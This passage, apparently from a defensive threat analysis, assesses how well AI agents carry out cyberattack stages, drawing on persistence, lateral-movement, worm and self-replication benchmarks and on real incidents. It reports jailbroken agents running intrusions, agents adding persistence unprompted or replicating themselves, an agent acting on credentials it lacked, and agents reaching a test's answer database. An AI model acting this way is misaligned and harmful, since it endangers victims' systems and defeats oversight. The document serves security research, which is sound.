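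Some PHP exploits did work, at least on decoy servers. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reported that Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, recorded attackers running code on them. But conditions on the decoys favoured the attackers, and some of their next commands failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reported that Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw millions of attempts after the patches came out. It was still unclear then whether any had succeeded against a real company. Break-ins often surface weeks or months later, so the lack of early reports is only weak evidence that the attempts failed.

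The hundreds of broken exploits don't give a failure rate for models, because nobody knows how many working ones attackers kept private. They mainly show that people published code without testing it. The PaperCut attacker tested exploits before the campaign and would have discarded ones like these. Defenders, however, had to check each post because it might have contained a working exploit.

### Malware written before the attack

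An attacker can also have a model write the malware before an attack, which leaves time to fix it. The most detailed account of such a project is *VoidLink* (2026), by the security company Check Point.

VoidLink is a collection of malware for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, with separate modules for exploring those servers and hiding on them. Analysts at Check Point Research first thought it was the work of several developers with expertise in a range of programming languages. Then they found that the developer had left source code, test results and planning documents on a server open to the internet.

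The project had no teams, though its documents described three working for as long as 30 weeks. One person probably started it in late November 2025 with TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant, and had the assistant write the plan, schedule and coding rules before any of the code. A test report dated 4 December, about a week after the start, describes working malware with more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point's researchers gave the recovered plans to a model in the same coding tool, it produced code that resembled the original in structure and content.

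The developer's contribution was small in volume but hard to replace. The developer supplied a minimal existing program, which the model later rewrote, and probably an outline of the design. With this method, the developer also tests the result, joins the parts and corrects the specifications after each stage. Check Point Research (2026) credited the developer with deep security knowledge and a disciplined method. Most criminals who discussed AI on the forums it monitored in January and February had neither, and their results were relatively crude. It warned that capable developers leave far fewer traces on these forums.

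VoidLink is strong evidence that AI can quickly produce advanced malware for someone who already understands malware. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same for amateurs, and no evidence about whether an agent could have used VoidLink unaided. Line counts don't measure quality, but Check Point's analysts took the program for professional work before they knew who had written it.

### When the attacker picks the victim first

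The PaperCut attacker chose the software first and then attacked whoever ran it. When Cloudflare's firewall stopped one attack, the campaign continued against other targets. A group that has decided to extort the tile wholesaler cannot switch targets so easily. If the wholesaler's exposed machines are up to date, the group needs a working password or an unpublished flaw.

Models can help find unpublished flaws, but the known cases have limitations. In May, Google described a zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular server management tool, but only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The flaw was an exception that the developers had written into the login rules, and Google says leading models are good at spotting this kind of contradiction. It also said that models struggle with the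 complicated access rules of large companies. Google alerted the tool's makers, possibly before anyone used the exploit.

Laboratory results are more impressive. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading AI systems, tested on realistic networks, also discovered previously unknown flaws in popular software projects. The need to find unpublished flaws is therefore less of a barrier than it was, but finding one in some popular program is easier than finding one in the particular program a chosen victim runs.

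## Persistence: staying on a compromised machine

An attacker can lose access to a machine even if nobody notices the attack. The connection can drop, or the machine can restart, which erases malware that exists only in memory and stops any other program that isn't set to start again. At the tile wholesaler, Sunday's updates or the clerk's new password would shut the attackers out. MITRE counts any change that preserves an attacker's access as persistence, so both a new user account and a hidden program qualify.

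Most tests of AI hacking end too early to measure persistence. Luo and colleagues counted a break-in as soon as the agent controlled the server, so an agent got full credit even if it would have lost access at the next restart. In AISI's ranges nobody shuts the intruder out, so an agent can finish the attack without making its access last. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) wrote that they saw significant potential for models in persistence, and criticized evaluators for neglecting it while concentrating on exploiting flaws. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (June 2026) still described agents as error-prone in the multi-step work that follows a break-in, but its evidence was a paper from 2023.

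### A test that begins after the break-in

In September 2026, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026), which they call the first benchmark devoted to persistence. The researchers gave an AI agent limited access to a machine, as if someone had already broken in, and told it to make the access last.

Each of the 203 tasks names a mechanism already on the system, such as user accounts, background services, scheduled tasks or plug-ins. The agent has 40 turns per task and must use that mechanism to keep a harmless test program running or to keep a way of logging in. It knows that its current access will end, but not exactly which interruptions will follow or how the researchers will check the result.

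When the agent has finished, the testing software cancels the agent's access, then kills programs, restarts services or reboots the machine, depending on the task. After each interruption it issues a new random code that the test program has to send back, so evidence from before the interruption doesn't count. Leaving a program running in the background isn't enough, because the system itself has to restart it. The software also checks that the machine's legitimate services still work.

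Chen and colleagues score each task on six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best when all five agents used the same scaffold.

| Level | What the agent has achieved | Tasks (of 203) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has written valid files or settings | 152 | 74.9% |
| 2 | The system has accepted and registered them | 114 | 56.2% |
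| 3 | The mechanism works under normal conditions | 98 | 48.3% |
| 4 | It still works after the original access ends | 94 | 46.3% |
| 5 | It recovers when services restart or the program dies | 93 | 45.8% |
| 6 | It recovers when the machine or its container restarts | 91 | 44.8% |
| Full success | The agent has also left legitimate services intact | 86 | 42.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.4% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-pro on 37.9%, GLM-5.2 on 31.5% and Kimi K2.6 on 27.6%. Each agent had three tries at each task, and a task counted as a success if any try succeeded.

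### Installing is harder than surviving

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 117 tasks, and in 105 of them its persistence mechanism never worked. It produced no valid files in 51 tasks, the system did not accept the files in 38, and the system accepted them but nothing ran in 16. The mechanism did work in 98 tasks, and in 91 of those (about 93%) it survived every interruption. The other four agents had survival rates between 92% and 97%.

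Survival is easy because the operating system restarts registered services after a reboot, whether the service is the wholesaler's stock database or an intruder's program. Once an agent has registered its program, it has little left to do. The 98 tasks were also probably easier than average, so the survival rate might fall if agents got that far on the harder ones. The 93% survival rate covers only restarts and cancelled passwords. Nobody was looking for the test program, and a search by an IT department could produce a very different rate.

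On the shared scaffold, every agent lost more tasks at Level 1 than in the step from Level 1 to Level 2. Kimi K2.6 failed to write valid files in over half of the tasks. Chen and colleagues call the step to Level 2 the bottleneck because it has the largest drop between neighbouring levels.

One task helps explain these early failures. The agent had an ordinary account on a Linux machine and had to get the software that keeps services running to accept the test program. DeepSeek-V4-pro looked up what its account was allowed to do, found a maintenance tool it could use, read how the tool worked, wrote the files in the required form and confirmed that the service had started. It passed all 11 checks. Kimi K2.6 identified the right part of the system but never looked up its account's permissions. It spent its turns searching the machine for phrases from its own instructions and ran out before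 writing any files. Because Kimi failed at the investigation stage, the test doesn't show whether it could have written them.

Better scaffolds help with this. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, which has dedicated tools for exploring a machine and editing files, it passed Level 1 in 78.7% of tasks, up from 62.1%. Its full success rate rose only from 40.4% to 43.7%, so most of the extra files did not lead to full success.

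The agents also did better when they got quick feedback on whether something had worked. Average success ranged from 40.0% to 47.5% across services, application plug-ins, accounts and startup settings. It was 19.2% for mechanisms triggered by a scheduled time or an event, and 16.3% for those that make a legitimate program load the attacker's code. A service either starts or produces an error message, while a badly written scheduled task may do nothing until its scheduled time and then fail silently. Chen and colleagues offer this difference in feedback only as a possible explanation, but it fits the earlier evidence from JADEPUFFER, whose agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds but never noticed that it had thrown away the encryption key.

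Some agents kept their access but damaged the machine, by corrupting a legitimate service or starting a second program that conflicted with it. Chen and colleagues did not count these results as successes. Across the five agents on the shared scaffold, 380 tasks reached Level 6 and 365 counted as successes, and this kind of damage explains the difference. The problem was more common across all attempts, including failed ones, where agents broke the integrity rules in roughly a fifth to a third of tasks. This could be the worst kind of mistake for a real attacker, because if the wholesaler's order system stops working, someone will look at the server and may find the intrusion.

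### What happens when the system refuses

For 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues could switch on security controls that real systems offer. In more than half of these, the system would accept a new component only with a valid cryptographic signature, which the agent did not have. Other controls restricted where software could come from or which login keys the machine would accept. The same agents attempted these tasks with the controls off and on.

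| Agent | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

The controls eliminated between two thirds and three quarters of each agent's successes. The weakest and strongest agents lost about the same proportion, which suggests that the controls did more than filter out clumsy attempts.

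Chen and colleagues say that the agents tended to treat a refusal as an ordinary error. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol sent its request to a protected installer four times with small changes, got the same refusal each time, and gave up. JADEPUFFER's agent seems to have coped better, since it stopped forging logins when Nacos rejected them and used other routes. But it was free to switch, whereas the benchmark specifies the mechanism and gives no credit for using another. Some of the repetition may therefore come from the instructions.

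In one of the remaining successes, GLM-5.2 bypassed a control through a gap in the control's file permissions. Someone configuring such a control at the wholesaler could easily leave the same kind of gap.

Chen and colleagues call these defences active, but the controls were fixed in advance, and no defender responded to the agent's actions. The controls may also have made some tasks impossible. The researchers confirmed that a person could solve all 203 original tasks, but if some of the protected versions have no solution, an agent's failure on them shows that the control works and doesn't measure the agent's ability. Either way, the result is good news only for organisations that use such controls, and the wholesaler, with its un-updated server, is closer to the "off" column.

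### Reasons to adjust the scores

Best-of-three scoring overstates how often the agents succeed here, as it did in Luo and colleagues' test. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a single try is between 14% and 42%. Each try also began on a fresh copy of the machine, whereas a real attacker trying again has to deal with whatever the first try left behind. But a failed installation usually doesn't end the attack, because the attacker still has the original foothold and can keep trying until they lose it.

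The comparison between scaffolds also favors Codex and Claude Code, because Chen and colleagues left out tasks that these scaffolds blocked. OpenAI's Codex blocked all three attempts at 22 tasks on safety grounds, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score with it was 81 of 181, or 44.8%, the highest in the study. Counting the 22 blocked tasks as failures would lower that score to 39.9%, below the same model's 42.4% on the plain scaffold. Counting the six tasks that Claude Code blocked would lower Claude Sonnet 5's score from 43.7% to 42.4%, still slightly above its score on the plain scaffold. An attacker would need to get past these refusals or use a model that doesn't refuse.

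Other features of the test probably make the agents look worse than they are. Forty turns is a tight limit, given that AISI's models were still getting further with tens of millions of tokens. The rules also barred the agents from gaining extra privileges. Real intruders try to do this early, and an administrator has far more ways to install something than an ordinary user. Most importantly, a real attacker can choose the mechanism and try another if one fails. Mechanisms on the same machine may well fail for the same reason, but having a choice should still help.

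The models tested are also out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy range, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. Nobody appears to have published CyberPersistBench scores for the newer models, but they would probably score much higher than 42%.

The mix of machines also matters, since only 36 of the 203 tasks ran on Windows, which most offices use, and the rest ran on Linux. The tools also differed from those in Luo and colleagues' study, where the best agent broke into 69% of servers in three tries with an older model. Their agents had a library of ready-made exploits, while Chen and colleagues' agents had to write everything themselves. This difference may partly explain why persistence looks harder than entry when the two sets of scores are compared.

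Staying on several machines is harder for an agent. Chen and colleagues also set 65 tasks in which the agent started on one machine and had to install the test program on others that it could not reach directly. Success fell to between 10.8% and 29.2%. Most failures again came before the program was working on every target. The five agents together reached that point in 79 cases, and the program survived on every target in 67 of them.

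### Agents keeping access in real intrusions

Criminals have already used AI agents for this stage. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a Spanish-speaking group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with the help of Claude. The group's conversations with the agent were on a server it left exposed. The operators had the agent install a backdoor (a hidden way back into the system), keep it running through scheduled tasks and add the group's login key to the victims' machines. They watched the agent and interrupted to correct it when it went off course. The case is evidence that an agent can do this work under supervision, but Trend Micro gives no count of the corrections, so we can learn little from it about how often an agent would succeed alone.

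Agents sometimes set up persistence unprompted. In the laboratory experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), agents had to copy themselves across a closed network. In two runs, an agent also set its copy to restart if anyone stopped it, once through the system's service manager and once through a scheduled task. The agents were neither told to do this nor rewarded for it. The researchers removed both mechanisms and did not test how long they would have lasted.

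Malbear Labs found evidence of the longest agent-run intrusion so far in an attacker's working files on an open server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, an agent running a DeepSeek model attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems for more than two weeks. The operator mostly sent short messages such as "Go on". The agent also gained a second foothold through a different flaw, which could preserve access if it lost the first. But the published account does not explain how the agent kept its access, and much of the rest depends on the agent's own reports, which Malbear may not have checked with the victims.

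### How long an attacker needs to stay

How much persistence matters depends on the attacker's plans. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for 14 days. In espionage cases the median was 122 days, and intruders using one particular backdoor stayed for nearly 400. Criminals, by contrast, mostly wanted to do their damage quickly.

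A simple calculation shows how much this changes the value of persistence. If events that would cut off an unprotected foothold happen at random, once a week on average, the chance that the foothold lasts *t* days is *e* to the power −*t*/7. The weekly rate is invented, and a neglected server might go months without a restart.

| Attack | Duration | Chance that an unprotected foothold lasts |
|---|---|---|
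| Slowest network takeover by the PaperCut agents | 144 minutes | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy | 15.4 hours | 91% |
| 3AM attack on British schools | 9 days | 28% |
| Median espionage case, 2025 | 122 days | less than one in ten million |

An agent that takes over a network in an afternoon can do almost entirely without persistence. The 3AM attackers needed it, partly because they seem to have waited for a weekend. Human decisions make attacks longer, so an attacker who keeps a person involved needs persistence more than one who lets the agent run, but also has someone available to install it. Poor persistence therefore limits fully automated extortion less than the scores suggest.

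The market for stolen access supports the same conclusion. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a ransomware group, and their own foothold now hardly has to last. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

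An attacker can also leave and come back. The cybersecurity company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including reinfecting machines it had already compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that did not run the attacker's tools, so nobody knows how well the reinfection works. JADEPUFFER's operator did return to the same server through the same flaw. Returning this way is easy if the victim never installs updates, but it stops working once the flaw is patched, whereas a well-installed backdoor can keep working.

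Espionage groups have the most to gain from agents that are good at persistence, and CyberPersistBench is least informative about them. According to Kutscher, they favour routers and similar network devices, which often can't run ordinary security software, and the backdoor that lasted nearly 400 days routinely survived reboots and clean-up attempts. None of the benchmark's 46 types of mechanism involves such a device. Many organisations also keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover an intruder of this kind, the record of how it got in is usually gone.

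## Propagation: moving from one machine to the next

The tile wholesaler's login server holds nothing worth a ransom, so an agent that could break into it but not move to other machines would earn the attacker very little. Luo and colleagues, who tested break-ins on one server at a time, wrote that an attack with real impact would also need to move automatically inside the victim's network.

Moving from one machine to the next can mean lateral movement towards one chosen machine or propagation through whichever machines are easiest to enter. Mistakes matter more in lateral movement. If the only copy of the backup server's password is on the bookkeeper's computer, the agent has to reach that computer first, and an error that closes its only route ends the attempt. The same error may delay just one copy of a worm, by a few hours at most.

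### An agent with one machine to reach

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), from the National Research Council Canada and the University of Windsor, tested lateral movement for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Autonomous Adversary*. They built an isolated Windows network in which central servers manage all accounts and permissions, as in many companies. An AI agent started on a machine it already controlled and had to read a protected file on another.

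In Scenario 1, an administrator was still logged in on the agent's starting machine, so the credentials it needed were close at hand. A security expert divided the attack into nine steps. Scenario 2 had ten steps and a longer route. The agent had to reach a workstation, recover a password from a locked archive there, use it to gain more rights, and then take control of the whole network before it could read the file.

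Each agent worked in three modes. In one, it followed the expert's list of steps, each with a test for success. In another, it received only the goal and wrote its own plan. In the autonomous mode, it also had to explore the network first to learn about the machines and accounts. The table lists the tasks each agent completed in its best run.

| Model | Scenario 1, expert's plan | Scenario 1, own plan | Scenario 1, autonomous | Scenario 2, expert's plan | Scenario 2, own plan | Scenario 2, autonomous |
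|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result | no result | no result | no result |

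Mamun and colleagues conclude that agents complete more of the work when an expert has planned it. The completion percentages are weak evidence for this, because agents without an expert's plan wrote their own lists of 9 to 20 tasks, and an agent can raise its score by listing easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro's highest completion rate in Scenario 1 was on a plan it wrote itself.

A fairer measure is whether the agent read the file. In Scenario 1, three of five models did so with the expert's plan and one of five with its own plan. None of the four that worked autonomously succeeded. These results support the researchers' conclusion, though with very few runs. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to succeed without the expert's plan. It never found the administrator's password, but switched to trying likely passwords against many accounts and reached the file by another path.

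No agent finished Scenario 2 with the expert's plan. They stalled at or before the seventh step, which required running code with administrator rights over the whole network.

These are best-case results, since the researchers ran each setting several times and published the best run. The expert had solved both scenarios by hand before writing the plans. The three perfect scores therefore show that an agent can carry out lateral movement in 17 to 33 minutes after a person has found the route. Finding the route might be most of the work for the group attacking the wholesaler.

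### Why the runs failed

Many commands failed for trivial reasons, such as misplaced quotation marks or instructions in a form the remote machine could not read. One agent needed four attempts to prepare its first machine. Another made nine attempts to start one program on a remote computer, which took 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Fully successful runs also included errors like these, so the errors mostly slowed the agents down.

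Other failures came from the environment, including program timeouts and failed downloads. DeepSeek's provider repeatedly rejected requests because it was receiving too many, so that model's low scores are weak evidence of its skill.

Password problems were harder to recover from. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens searching for credentials, found none, and carried on as if it had them. It tried an old administrator password on a machine where it was not valid, and never reached the file. Claude made the same kind of mistake when working for the GTG-1002 spies, claiming to have passwords that did not work.

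In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had five other models read the complete log of each of the best runs and judge what had held the agent back. In Scenario 1, 5 of 20 verdicts on the expert-planned runs were that the agent had not meaningfully changed its approach after a failure. The count rose to 15 of 20 when agents followed their own plans and 20 of 20 when they worked autonomously. In Scenario 2, it was 20 of 20 even with the expert's plan. A typical agent switched tools but kept the assumption that had failed, for example that the password for one account would open another.

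No person checked these verdicts, and the five judges often disagreed about the main cause of a failure. But they agreed fairly well that the scaffold had contributed, finding this in 124 of 145 verdicts. The scaffold used the same model to act and to decide whether each action had worked, so when an agent wrongly believed it had a password, the same model checked that belief. This check sometimes accepted that a program had started as proof that it had done its job. An attacker could fix this without a better model.

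The models are also old, dating from late 2025. Since then, agents have moved through AISI's Zero Energy range and, in the PaperCut campaign, through real companies' networks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the production database that held the answers to their test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Canadian results are therefore better evidence of how lateral movement fails than of how often it fails today.

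### A worm that writes its own attacks

The Toronto worm has an easier goal than the Canadian agents. Each copy only has to find some machine it can break into and start another copy there. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers released the worm from a single machine into a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which ran Linux or Windows or imitated devices such as cameras and sensors. The worm had no advance information about the network. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

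The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Models of this size tend to retry attacks that have already failed, lose track of passwords they have found and write faulty code, so the researchers put much of their effort into the scaffold. It takes the worm through eight phases, from looking for machines to starting the new copy, and a program checks that the worm has achieved the goal of each phase before it continues. After repeated failures, the scaffold makes the model try a different approach. It also keeps notes, looks up published flaws and shares stolen passwords among the copies. The Canadian agents lacked many of these features.

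The table shows the average results. The last column compares each row with the row above it.

| What the worm achieved | Machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm's reported exploitation rate of 73.8% leaves out the machines where it never found the weakness. Across all 33 machines in the network, the rate is 70%. The reported figure for copying, 61.8%, does cover all 33, so quoting it alongside the 73.8% makes the worm look slightly better at breaking in than it was.

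A single attempt to gain administrator access worked 44% of the time. In about two thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen the right weakness and a suitable technique but written faulty attack code. In another quarter, it had identified the type of weakness but could not find its exact location.

Other copies then tried again, which is why the worm took over far more than 44% of the machines. If the tries had been independent, as the simplest retry calculation assumes, a week of them should have captured almost every machine. But the worm failed on an average of about eight machines whose weakness it had already found, probably because it kept making the same mistakes on them. It succeeded 72% of the time when trying to gain more privileges on Linux machines, but only 34% to 49% of the time against web applications, Windows privileges and machines that needed a stolen password. An office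 full of Windows computers, like the wholesaler's, would therefore have been harder for it than the average suggests.

It did better against three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). The scaffold gave the model public descriptions of the flaws. For two of the flaws, these included instructions for exploiting them, so the model had to apply a known method rather than invent one. A patch published this week would do little to protect the wholesaler next week if nobody had installed it.

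Several times, a copy of the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers expected the worm's logs to be unreliable, so they also inspected the machines directly and counted only results that both the logs and the inspections confirmed. This makes their numbers more reliable than those in most reports of attacks by agents, which often depend on the agent's own account.

### Copying the model as well as the malware

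Every copy of such a worm needs access to a model, either one that runs elsewhere or one it installs on a machine with a powerful enough GPU. The Toronto worm can use either, and its designers argue that defenders could not stop it by shutting down any single machine.

The 15 long runs did not test that claim. To save GPUs, the researchers served all the copies from a shared pool outside the network. A copy's requests passed back through its parent copies to the first infected machine, so disconnecting that machine would presumably have left every copy without a model.

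The researchers tested installation separately, on the five machines they had designated as having GPUs, and gave the agent administrator credentials at the start. The agent installed the model and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). It started a copy that used a model elsewhere in 30 of 32 attempts (94%). Even ordinary copying depended on tools the researchers had written in advance, because the agent kept making errors when it tried to set up the software by itself, so people had done a good deal of the work behind the 88% in the table.

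Earlier tests of self-copying did not require AI systems to break into another machine. Researchers at Fudan University instructed AI systems to replicate themselves, and *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes a version in which the system also told its replica to make further copies. A few months later, the group's *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. These systems already had access to the machines they copied themselves to, so the result is evidence that they can install software, rather than that they can spread through a network.

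AISI measured a rise in models' success rate on self-replication tasks from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. AISI had not seen a model try to replicate without prompting.

That work, by the non-profit Palisade Research, added the break-in. An agent had to exploit a flaw in a web application, find login details, and install a working model on the server. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameters, so Claude could not copy itself and installed an open-weight model instead. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 (released May 2025) succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 6 of 37, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 29 of 36. All three took control of the server in nearly every run, so almost all the improvement came after the break-in, in moving about 119 gigabytes of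 model files and getting the model to answer.

Open-weight models that copied themselves did less well, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. This fits Anthropic's later finding about small models.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. This was one successful chain, and other results suggest that such chains would be rare. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, made a working copy in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The Palisade researchers restarted each successful copy themselves before the next hop. If each hop allowed only one try, about one chain in 900 would get through all three.

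The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and kept the login details for the whole server inside the web application, which real applications rarely do. The agent had the address of its next target, and that target had a GPU. Palisade thinks finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside the laboratory. The wholesaler almost certainly has no such server. A worm could still infect the wholesaler's computers, but only if the copies could keep calling a model hosted elsewhere.

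### What a real network would change

A worm keeps growing only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. Let *a* be the number of attacks a copy can make in that time, *d* the share of machines with a weakness it can use, and *q* the chance that an attack on such a machine produces a new copy. The worm grows if *a* × *d* × *q* exceeds 1.

For the Toronto worm, *q* was about 39%, because 44% of attempts gained administrator access and 88% of those led to a copy. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine, so *d* was 1 and a copy needed three attacks to more than replace itself. If, hypothetically, one machine in 20 had a usable weakness, a copy would need about 52. Nobody knows the true share for an ordinary office. It would also change during an attack, since a password stolen from one machine may open several others that have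 no flaw.

The test network also let every machine contact every other, which the researchers call a worst case. Many real networks are divided, so a warehouse computer cannot reach the accounts server directly. This lowers *a* because each copy has fewer machines to attack. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these divisions still break the worm's paths, as do patching, cancelling stolen credentials and isolating infected machines.

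The lack of defenders affects *a* most. The machines ran no antivirus or firewall software, and nobody was looking for copies to remove. The worm did not try to hide, so an alert security team could probably have cut off many copies before they had made three attacks. The experiments give a good estimate of *q* on weak machines, but almost no information about *a* in a company with active defenders.

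The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, while WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days. The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first, although one would expect it to accelerate as more copies joined in. This may be because all the copies in a run shared the equivalent of about two GPUs. A worm that captured GPUs would gain computing power as it spread, but it might start with less than the experiment provided, so the test could have made the worm look either faster or slower than a real one.

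Five days may still be fast enough, since Mandiant found that intruders go undetected for a median of 14 days, though most of those intruders were presumably more careful to avoid notice. The wholesaler's two IT people would have a better chance against this worm than against WannaCry if they noticed the first strange login, but little chance if they were both away that week.

The Toronto researchers reply that the failed attempts reflect the coding ability of a small model from 2025, "not a fundamental constraint on the approach". They expect these limits to shrink, and they expect faster models and hardware to shorten the five days. Both expectations are reasonable. Most of the failures were coding errors, and Palisade's results show how quickly such problems can ease. Among the open-weight models it tested, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor of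 the same size did so in 4 of 31.

However, a better model would not put flaws on secure machines or connect the parts of a divided network. On these points, the researchers say they set out to test whether the worm could reason about unfamiliar machines and adapt to them, not whether it could search a mostly secure network or survive defenders. That is a fair way to design an experiment, but it leaves open whether the worm would spread in a real company.

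The Zero Energy results weaken the objection about planted flaws, because the Astra models found a route through a better protected network on their own. But those commercial models run on their provider's servers, so a worm can't carry them from machine to machine. An agent doing lateral movement doesn't need to carry its model, and it can go straight to the backups without installing anything on a warehouse terminal.

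That makes lateral movement more practical for most extortionists, even though a single agent has fewer chances to recover from its mistakes than a network full of copies. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also worried less about AI spreading by itself than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. A worm suits an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible, or who wants to use thousands of other people's machines and doesn't care which ones.

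## Evasion: avoiding detection and removal

An agent that goes straight for the tile wholesaler's backups has to reach them before somebody stops it. Most of the results so far come from networks where nobody was trying to stop the agent. On a defended network, getting noticed is probably the most common reason an attack fails, so it makes up much of *f*, the chance of a fatal failure.

### How defenders notice malware

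Defenders look for malware in four main ways. Scanners compare files with code patterns from known malware. Monitoring software watches what programs and accounts do on a machine. Network tools record which machines contact each other and how much data leaves. People read the alerts and investigate the ones that look serious.

Suppose attackers start encrypting the wholesaler's files on a Saturday night. If they use well-known ransomware, the scanner detects and blocks it. If the program is new, the scanner finds no match, but the monitoring software may detect that thousands of documents are being rewritten within a few minutes. The network tools may flag a warehouse terminal contacting the backup server for the first time. One of the two IT people may phone the clerk, who says she never logged in.

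Rewriting a malicious program changes the code that scanners check, but not what the program has to do. Ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a password thief still has to read passwords and send them somewhere. Having a model rewrite the code every hour therefore helps attackers less than it might seem. Viruses were already altering their own code around 1990, which is one reason security companies stopped relying on known patterns alone.

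Unit 42's collection of AI-linked malware supports this. SecurityWeek reports that existing defences caught every sample with the methods that catch ordinary malware, including running the file in a sealed test environment, watching its behaviour, and looking for irregularities in the digital signature that should prove who published it. But Unit 42 was reporting on its own employer's products, and its collection could not include malware that nobody had caught.

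### Malware that asks a model to hide it

Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and described it that November. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software. Its developer wanted it to periodically ask Gemini for new code that antivirus software would not recognise, and one version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. But the developer had switched off the function that would install the new code, and other features were unfinished. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

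Tony Gee, an expert quoted by Assured Intelligence (2025), gave another reason PROMPTFLUX didn't work: "Gemini doesn't know how to evade AV" (antivirus software). That may have been true of the small Gemini model PROMPTFLUX used, but any new release could change that. The program's reliance on Gemini is a weakness that will last longer, because hourly requests give network tools traffic to detect and Google an account to close, which Google did.

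PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET discovered, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with the place to tap or swipe. Early reports described this as a way of keeping the malicious app running. Google examined PROMPTSPY in May 2026 and found that the developers had left the model's goal open, so the same module could probably do other tasks on the phone. The malware also obstructs attempts to uninstall it, apparently without using Gemini.

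Google disabled the accounts behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it on Google Play. People can install Android apps from other sources, so it is unclear whether PROMPTSPY infected anyone. It is also unclear how often the model tapped the right place on the screen.

The table sets these two beside other model-calling malware that Google has described.

| Malware | What the model is for | Status, according to Google |
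|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | rewriting the malware so that antivirus software misses it | experimental, not in use |
| HONESTCUE | writing code for the attack's next stage | probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | operating the victim's phone | accounts disabled, no copies on Google Play |
| PROMPTSTEAL | writing commands that collect documents | in use by a Russian state-backed group against Ukraine |
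| QUIETVAULT | searching the victim's machine for passwords and keys | in use in real attacks |

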